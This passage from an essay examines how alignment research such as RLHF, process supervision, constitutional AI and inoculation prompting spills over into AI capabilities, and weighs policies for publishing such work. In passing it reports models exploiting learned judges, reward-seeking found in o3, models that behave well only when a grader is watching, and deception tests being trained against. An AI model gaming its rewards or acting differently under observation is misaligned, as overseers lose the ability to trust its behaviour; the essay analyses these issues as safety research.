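Several people who worked on process supervision later helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. Lightman appears in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Lightman and colleagues thank Daniel Selsam and Giambattista Parascandolo for contributing to MathMix, the maths text on which they trained their models. Selsam later led a team whose work contributed to o1, according to All Global News' *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, and OpenAI has called Parascandolo instrumental in developing o1. Alex Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach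 AI to Reason Like Humans?* that he was on the MathGen team.

This shows that experience and perhaps data carried over, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to tell whether the model learned from step-by-step rewards.

Other groups provide clearer evidence. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models cites Lightman and colleagues for the reward models Meta used to remove training solutions with faulty steps. Several teams also developed methods that don't need human labellers, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, which *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists among the successors to Lightman and colleagues' work. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that these methods have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This is much cheaper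 than human labelling, but it preserves the capability benefit better than the safety benefit, because the score measures whether a step leads to the right answer rather than whether a person approves of it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took another route with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewards for maths and code that depend only on fixed rules, which check whether the final answer is correct and whether the output has the required format. DeepSeek had tried process rewards early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that it gave them up because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and because a model trained against a learned judge of steps ends up exploiting the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds that process rewards might have kept R1 from learning to notice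 and correct its own mistakes.

R1, which was trained without process supervision, came out four months after o1's first release and performed about as well on reasoning. Process supervision therefore wasn't necessary for a model of that quality. Even if OpenAI used it for o1 and saved time by doing so, it probably had only a small effect on when the world got reasoning models.

### Verifiable rewards

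Rewards that a program can check, such as a matching answer or a passed test, have probably raised capabilities more than anything else in this section. They account for much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 that Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning. Choosing such a reward is a decision about what to train for, so it could be counted as outer research, which would make outer research look by far the more dangerous kind.

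But spillover includes only the effects of safety research, and these rewards mostly came from work aimed at improving performance. Researchers had long trained agents on game scores, and by 2022 they were rewarding language models for writing code that passed its tests.

Alignment research may still have helped indirectly. OpenAI's alignment researchers were among the first to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and Christiano recalls that this took significant new infrastructure. Once a company has a system for training a language model against a reward model, it can replace the reward model with a program that checks answers. Nobody has estimated how much time reusing the system saved.

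Companies also combine rule-based and learned rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules for questions with checkable answers and a reward model for others, such as creative writing. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's last stage of training added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety after earlier stages had established its reasoning.

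### AI critics and AI feedback

As models improve, their mistakes become harder for people to spot, so scalable oversight researchers have tried using AI to help. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, which gave the team examples of what a good critique should catch. Reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

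Finding errors in training data is useful to anyone who trains models. Alignment research may have been reused even earlier, in MathMix, whose largest component was about 500 million tokens of data on grading critiques. Lightman and colleagues don't explain the data's origin, but OpenAI's alignment team had published research on model-written critiques the year before.

AI feedback replaces the human who compares answers. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and those judgments are used to train the reward model. Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful outputs, but the method works for other qualities too. Google researchers found in 2023 that AI feedback was about as good as human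 feedback for training models to summarize. DeepSeek, a competitor, gave unusually direct evidence of reuse when it named constitutional AI as the approach it used for V3 on questions that no rule could check, with the model's own votes as feedback.

Similar methods appeared in 2025. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 partly on the model's own judgments of its answers against written criteria. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs with a reward from a second model that looked for flaws, and a further check tested whether those flaws were real. Scalable oversight researchers had proposed something close to this, but mathematicians would obviously want proofs checked anyway, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The record for 2026 is thinner because the leading companies publish little about how they train their strongest models.

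### Research with little effect, and training with a cost

Plenty of research on objectives has had no visible effect on capabilities. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied RLHF with several human teachers who are reliable about different things. They simulated four such teachers and trained an agent to walk. The agent earned an average reward of 259 when teachers were chosen at random and 890 when the most expert teacher answered each question. But choosing the expert required knowing each teacher's expertise, which a developer working with real people wouldn't know.

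Daniels-Koch and Freedman also filled in Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire. They answered that the work did not directly advance any applied task, but that better reward modelling could speed up capabilities in general and let less specialized people train advanced systems. They expected the work to be good for safety on balance, but said they were uncertain.

Debate and related methods also had little effect for years. Christiano had expected them to start working once models reached several billion parameters, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

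Other methods made models worse at some tasks. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, among other tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, though the model still lagged on several tests. GPT-4's average exam score stayed steady after similar training, but some individual scores changed a lot. Its SAT maths score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, while its score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an exam for graduate admissions, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the version without this training did 3–5% better on medical questions than the one OpenAI released. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less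 accurate.

### Cases of similar maturity

The table matches cases by how far they have been developed. Comparing RLHF with a typical inner alignment paper would be unfair, because RLHF had years of work and a large company behind it.

| Stage | Inner alignment research | Outer alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| In use at AI companies | Inoculation prompting: developers can keep flawed training data; nobody has published the saving | RLHF: compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 for following instructions, none on many benchmarks |
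| One company paper that others built on | Induction heads: partly inspired Hyena, with a gain of about 1.2 on ordinary text | Process supervision: gain of about 8 on competition maths |
| Small demonstration | Price equation for traits: explains changes after they happen | Expertise problem: works with simulated teachers |

The middle row is the fairest match because each paper came from one AI company and gave other researchers an idea they developed further. Hyena's figure comes from its 18% saving in computation at almost the same perplexity, and only part of that saving can be credited to the induction heads paper. Process supervision has the larger figure, but only in one subject, while a better architecture helps with every kind of text. Process supervision also took far more labour, since 800,000 labels would take over 1,000 hours even at five seconds each.

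In the top row, the outer case has clearly had more effect so far, but it has also had more time. RLHF took more than four years to get from Christiano's 2017 paper to OpenAI's default models for customers, whereas Anthropic was using inoculation in production within months of its publication. Two small teams developed inoculation, so its spillover per year of work could turn out to be as high as RLHF's.

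## What follows for publishing

The record doesn't support a policy of publishing outer alignment research freely and holding back inner alignment research, or the reverse. RLHF and the work on simulated teachers are both outer research, but RLHF helped create a mass-market product, while the work on simulated teachers has had no visible effect on capabilities. Among inner findings, inoculation prompting lets companies keep flawed training data, while the test that exposed reward-seeking in o3 gives them little they could sell. Researchers also disagree about where the line between the branches falls. By Wentworth's definition, even CoinRun is an outer failure, so a researcher who wanted to publish could often relabel the work.

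Some differences in risk between individual findings are visible before publication. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. They see less risk in techniques for detecting what a network represents, and very little in one more example of a known kind of circuit (a group of connected parts in a network that together perform a task). These distinctions apply equally well to inner and outer research, and are more useful for deciding what to do with a finding than whether it came from inner or outer research. A rule for whole categories would still make sense if nobody could judge individual findings. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* holds roughly this view, and expects that people often learn only years after publication whether an insight helped safety or capabilities.

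### Graded circulation

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing an audience to suit each finding, and list four levels of audience. The narrowest is a few trusted people who receive a private draft. The next is the readership of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which probably has a higher share of people who care about alignment than that of any other public venue. A preprint reaches academics, who rarely count blog posts as research. A conference paper reaches the widest and most mixed audience. Under this approach, findings that could do a lot to advance capabilities would start as private drafts, and the rest would be shared widely.

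Work shared at one level can spread to a wider audience. Many academics learned of Nanda's grokking work through a Twitter thread that went viral. The scheme is still reasonable because most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small number of people working on similar problems, and a private draft can reach many of them. Wider publication mainly brings in newcomers, helps authors' careers and makes the field more respectable, though it also attracts criticism from people the authors don't know.

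A private round is valuable because publication can't be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a harmless finding is worth 1 unit and publishing a harmful one costs 4. If p is the chance that the finding is harmful, then

value of publishing at once = (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

Now suppose that a few trusted readers can reliably tell whether the finding is harmful, and that waiting for them costs a tenth of the benefit. The author publishes only if they approve:

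value of a private round first = 0.9 (1 − p)

The private round is better whenever p is above about 2.4%, so it is worth doing even for findings that are very probably harmless. But this depends on the readers being able to tell harmful findings from harmless ones. If they can't, waiting only wastes time, and the author should publish at once when p is below 20% and not at all when it is higher.

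There are reasons for caution about publishing besides capability spillover. If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests but still deceive in other ways. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest keeping some tests in reserve. Future models may also read about how people evaluate them. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, mentions a related worry that models trained on claims about misaligned AI will behave that way. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, such documents had only a small effect, which didn't generalize to new scenarios. Developers can also filter such documents out of their training data, which seems better than not publishing the research.

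### Choosing the research instead of hiding it

Neel Nanda thinks publication rules matter less than the choice of research, because a researcher whose result would do harm when published could probably have found a better project. He wants the field to give status to people who explain models well, and would be sad to see it reward people for making models better. He thinks it's worth asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding. He considers indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, too hard to predict, and says newcomers worry about them far too much.

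Stephen Casper reaches a similar conclusion from the risks of misuse and copying. If work is too risky to publish, he says, it may often be good to avoid doing it. He wants people who do risky work to have given up any stake in the profits it might bring. He thinks interpretability methods that reduce a network's performance may be especially worth publishing.

This advice works best when the danger is visible at the start, which it often isn't in research on training. Betley and colleagues, who were studying models trained on insecure code, could hardly have foreseen that their results would help motivate a method that also raised coding scores. Soares expects such surprises to become more common. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guesses that interpretability research is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he thinks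 that if it makes enough progress to matter for safety, it will find serious capability improvements first, and that it should become private before then. He would like researchers at different organizations to share results freely within a network whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also says keeping direct capability research private is much more important.

The most restrictive view is that alignment researchers should start keeping almost all ideas about AI to private conversations now. Its supporters argue that nearly any insight into AI also helps capability researchers, who have more people and money to exploit it. They think even a small contribution to capabilities is worth avoiding, and that merely drawing attention to an idea that is already public can be harmful.

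Critics reply that ideas which greatly help capabilities are hard to find, and that AI companies already have more suggestions than they can test but don't know which ones work. The critics add that people far from the frontier tend to overestimate how new their ideas are, and that people who are afraid to discuss capabilities may stop thinking about them, which makes alignment harder. If the critics are right, authors should worry less about publishing a speculation than about publishing an experiment that confirms it. An alignment team that notices a possible improvement to an architecture could mention it in a sentence without spending weeks testing how well it works.

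### The costs of secrecy

Outside researchers often need to check findings about training. vigji could test Olmo 3 for reward-seeking because the o3 study had described its method. Dubiński and colleagues showed that inoculated models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training data, which developers relying on inoculation needed to know. A small private group might have missed both results.

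Secrecy also slows the development of tools. A commenter on Soares's post compares interpretability tools with early cars and programming libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models. That may be a bad trade if the remaining safety work is mostly serial, as in Soares's argument about time. But the comparison shows that secrecy hinders the development of software much more than it hinders the development of a single theoretical insight.

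Publishing less also hurts recruitment. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, thinks that alignment can't grow quickly without academics, who would join because the problems are interesting or bring them status. The commenter expects them to prefer dual-use problems, but still thinks this would be better than the capability papers they publish now. Another commenter objects that capability researchers will give the most prestige to the alignment work most useful to them. Both could be right, in which case openness would make the field larger and shift it towards work with more spillover.

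Small groups probably lose the most when findings go unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that outside researchers have to guess what AI companies are working on. They may repeat a company's unpublished work, or avoid an important problem because they wrongly assume a company is working on it. The post also reports a former OpenAI employee's comment that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which would help companies whose staff live in the same city and know one another. An unpublished finding could therefore reach a rival company before it reached a university on another continent.

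In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest a compromise in which researchers share some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards for powerful AI. They admit this goes against scientific norms and makes findings harder to check and build on, so they think it will often be the wrong choice. Limited sharing seems most suitable for a result that a few safety teams could use immediately and outsiders could do little to improve.

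### Research aimed at models' values

Garrett Baker, then an independent alignment researcher, proposed focusing on models' values in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*. This would reduce spillover without much secrecy.

Baker assumes that capability is easier to improve than alignment and that more people work on it. Someone who explores a network without a particular aim will find whatever is easiest to find, and most of that will be useful for capability. Studying only how training shapes values will produce fewer findings, but more of them will concern alignment. Baker's rule for reporting is to publish only the results that bear on the chosen problem. The research can still be ambitious or theoretical, as long as the researcher can roughly predict its use and that use is alignment.

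The proposal would restrict some central inner alignment research. Baker worries about methods for locating optimization algorithms inside networks, which researchers would need to find a mesa-optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. Such methods could greatly help alignment, but Baker thinks they could help capabilities even more. Baker would therefore share them only with safety teams at AI companies and a group of trusted outsiders.

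One commenter warned that targeted research could miss unknown problems, and also questioned the assumption that capabilities benefit more because they are easier to improve. If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas the first workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. Baker's main example is also weaker than it seems, because a method similar to the steering method that came from research on values was developed at about the same time and drew on exploratory work on a network trained to play the board game Othello.

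A fix for reward-seeking is a useful test of the proposal. Suppose a team discovers that a small change to reinforcement learning stops models from aiming at whatever the grader rewards. The finding meets Baker's conditions because it is about values and its predictable use is alignment. But AI companies would want it immediately, because customers will pay for agents that don't cheat. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives methods that reliably reduce reward hacking as an example of safety work that companies might hide from competitors. If the fix also worked with badly designed graders, a company could train on many tasks that it now has to repair or throw away.

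Research on values can have a large spillover when it produces a fix. The proposal works better for diagnosis, because a test that shows whom a model is trying to please, like the one used on o3, is valuable to a safety team but gives a capability team little to build on. Still, the fix should not stay secret. It makes a model safer only if the model's developer uses it, and the companies that most need it may be those with the weakest safety teams. In this case, its commercial value is also why developers would adopt it.

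### When a solved objective misleads

Even without capability spillover, research on objectives can do harm by giving developers false confidence. Suppose someone publishes a method for scoring outputs exactly as people would want, even outputs too complicated for people to judge. Developers train a model with it, see excellent behaviour and conclude that they have solved alignment. But as CoinRun showed, a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended goal. A model that behaved well only because it expected a grader to be watching would also score perfectly.

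This is one form of what Guest and colleagues call the false sense of security problem, in which alignment work leads people to underestimate the remaining risk. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't make its Bing chatbot better behaved. The chatbot's threats and insults did little damage and made more people aware of alignment problems. The methods available at the time might have hidden those problems in Bing but failed on later systems.

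The hazard is probably greatest in outer research, though not limited to it. If researchers solved only the inner problem, models would faithfully pursue flawed objectives. Developers would notice some of the flaws through bad answers but miss others, as the human judges did when the simulated claw only appeared to grasp the ball. If researchers solved only the outer problem, every output that developers checked during training could be exactly right.

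Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", which can arise even if developers know the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gains 1 unit by releasing a model and loses 10 if it causes a catastrophe, while society gains 2 and loses 100. The developer will release the model if the risk is below 10%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 2%. At a risk of 15%, the developer does not release the model. If a partial solution cuts the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and society has an expected loss of 3 units (2 − 0.05 × 100). A better solution that cut the risk to 1% would give society an expected gain of 1 unit.

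There are reasonable arguments for publishing a partial solution anyway. Researchers can describe what it leaves unsolved, and other people may then supply the missing part. Keeping it secret is a bet that a small group can finish the work alone, and it achieves nothing if developers will build dangerous systems regardless of the state of alignment research. A counterargument is that a warning about learned goals won't influence a developer who doesn't believe that wrong learned goals are a serious problem.

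Demonstrating a method's failure is likely to be more persuasive than warning about it. Researchers could train a model with their method, show that it scores almost perfectly, and then show a situation in which it pursues a different goal from the intended one. If they can't produce such a failure, they should at least report what they tried. Guest and colleagues similarly want researchers to state whether a technique is likely to keep working as systems become more capable. For most partial solutions, this kind of disclosure seems better than secrecy, because developers can't guard against a failure they don't know about.

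### What organizations do

Some safety organizations have adopted versions of graded circulation. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives every new project the highest level of privacy by default, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify it. Apollo limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical and removes it from publications. Before an experiment begins, Apollo also checks that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, which is close to what Nanda and Casper recommend. Apollo has still published research on how training produces misaligned traits under these rules.

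Conjecture, an alignment company founded in 2022, announced at its launch that it would disclose nothing by default. It planned to review every piece of work internally and to ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish it. The company thought serious work on aligning current kinds of AI would almost certainly turn up ways to improve capabilities. It said it aimed to make sharing deliberate rather than as difficult as possible.

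Less is public about the publishing rules at the largest AI companies. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff up to mid-2025, and they don't fully agree. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk (risks to humanity's survival). Another former employee, Steven Adler, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. These statements may all be true, since French-Owen was talking mostly about practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, and Gao acknowledged that his experience might be unusual.

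The post describes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers in 2025 and required authors to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. An Anthropic employee told the post's author in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The author had the impression that Anthropic weighed the benefits of each result against dual-use risks and commercial costs. In 2025 another Anthropic researcher said staff were generally very free to publish, but that writing papers took time from other work.

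OpenAI and Anthropic still publish research on learned goals, and both had authors on Apollo's December 2026 paper about how traits spread in training. Outer research may be less likely to be published. One forum commenter believes that scalable oversight is a large share of the safety research at AI companies, and that the companies probably don't want to publish it by default because it is so useful for capabilities. This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible, since CriticGPT found errors in ChatGPT's training data and DeepSeek reused constitutional AI for V3. If the commenter is right, the spillover from outer research is larger than published papers suggest.

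A company that keeps a dual-use finding secret may be trying to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, may want the advantage for itself, or both. Even with good motives, it hasn't prevented spillover if its own capability researchers use the finding. Preventing that would require keeping the result from most of its own staff as well as from competitors. Companies could share more through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't mention methods for making models safer, which a company with a weak safety team would most need.

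### A circuit that explains in-context learning

If a team finds a circuit that accounts for most of a model's in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads, safety researchers get a better idea of how the model's behaviour might change over a long prompt. The same finding also gives architecture designers a reason to test their designs for that skill.

Designers need much less detail than safety researchers. A designer can act on one sentence, such as a statement that in-context learning depends heavily on recalling what followed an earlier token. A safety researcher who wants to check that claim needs the measurements, the experiments in which the team removed parts of the model, and preferably the code. Publishing only a short summary would therefore give designers most of what they can use while making the result much less useful for safety.

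This supports sharing a finding privately first, then publishing it in full or not at all. The first readers should include someone who understands architecture design and can judge whether the circuit suggests anything new. For induction heads, such a reader could have said that designers already had a recall test and reason to use it, which would have favoured publishing. A circuit that suggested a new kind of layer should stay private for longer. In either case, the team shouldn't build the layer to see how well it works, because that would be capability research, and the result would be more useful to a designer than the circuit itself.

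### A data change that stops a bad trait spreading

Inoculation prompting is the obvious example. It helps any developer with flawed training data, as well as users who would otherwise get a model that cheats or flatters them. Developers need almost no detail to use it, since the method fits in a sentence.

A technique that can be described so briefly is hard to keep secret, and two teams found this one independently, so withholding one paper would hardly have delayed capability researchers. Withholding both would have delayed them, but it would also have delayed the safety benefit, which depends on developers using the technique.

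These reasons therefore favour publishing widely and early, in a preprint and at a conference. The authors can do the most good by reporting failures thoroughly. A developer who reads only that the technique removes a bad trait may be falsely reassured, as in the earlier cases, and release a model that still shows the trait after certain prompts. The paper that reports the good results should also include tests with prompts that resemble the training data.

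Deciding whether to publish would be harder if only one team was likely to find the data change and it let developers use a huge supply of previously worthless data. Even then, keeping it secret for long would be hard to justify if the trait were dangerous and other companies were already training on similar data. The team could first share the method with safety staff at those companies, then publish once the staff had tested it.

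### An equation for the traits that training favours

The selection equation that Soubki and colleagues applied to language models mainly helps safety researchers, since a capability team can see its scores rise without it. To use it, a researcher needs the model from before and after an update and a reliable way to score the trait being studied. The mathematics is decades old, so restricting it would gain nothing, and presenting it at a conference would reach people who could find mistakes or better ways to measure traits.

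Publishing the scoring methods needs more thought, because a developer might train against a team's only good test for reward-seeking. The team can publish enough examples for others to check its conclusions and keep a separate set private for testing future models.

An equation that made accurate forecasts would be riskier to publish, because a company could use it to abandon poor training runs early. The general theory would probably be of limited use for this without measurements from large runs, which show how quickly traits spread in practice and how far a forecast can be trusted. Those measurements should be shared privately at first with people who test models for dangerous traits, who could check whether the forecasts hold for reward-seeking as well as for ordinary skills. If the forecasts worked only for skills, there would be little safety reason to publish the measurements.
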